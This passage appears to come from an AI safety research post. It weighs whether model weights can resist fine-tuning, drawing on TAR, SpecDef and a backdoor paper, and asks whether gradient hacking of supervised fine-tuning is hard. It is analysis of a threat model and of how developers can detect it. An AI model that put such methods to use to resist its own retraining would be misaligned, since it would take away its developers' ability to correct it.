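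There is good evidence that some weights can make a given fine-tuning run fail. TAR partially succeeded at this, although its models were so damaged that they barely count as useful. SpecDef is clearer evidence, since it stopped AdamW and left the model's general abilities almost unchanged. For plain gradient descent, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that every neural network has an equivalent of similar size whose gradient is zero for any loss, so gradient descent never changes it.

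None of this is evidence that a model's weights can resist every fine-tuning run within a given budget. TAR failed when attackers changed common fine-tuning settings. SpecDef withstood several optimizers, but Rosati and colleagues showed that an informed attacker can restore fast training by enlarging the model, and a developer could do the same during a capability test. SpecDef would also be hard to overlook in such a test, because fine-tuning on harmless data would fail too and the enlarged singular values are easy to measure.

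These failures also do not rule out such weights. Only particular methods failed, and the known theoretical limits do not cover every way of slowing training.

If resistance means surviving one particular fine-tuning run, TAR has already found resistant weights, so neither of the two possibilities in the post's third step is true. If it means surviving every run within a budget, TAR failed to find such weights, and a model with fewer resources would probably fail too. The conclusion that gradient hacking of SFT is hard therefore holds best for developers who vary the optimizer, learning rate and warmup, and investigate when a run breaks the model.
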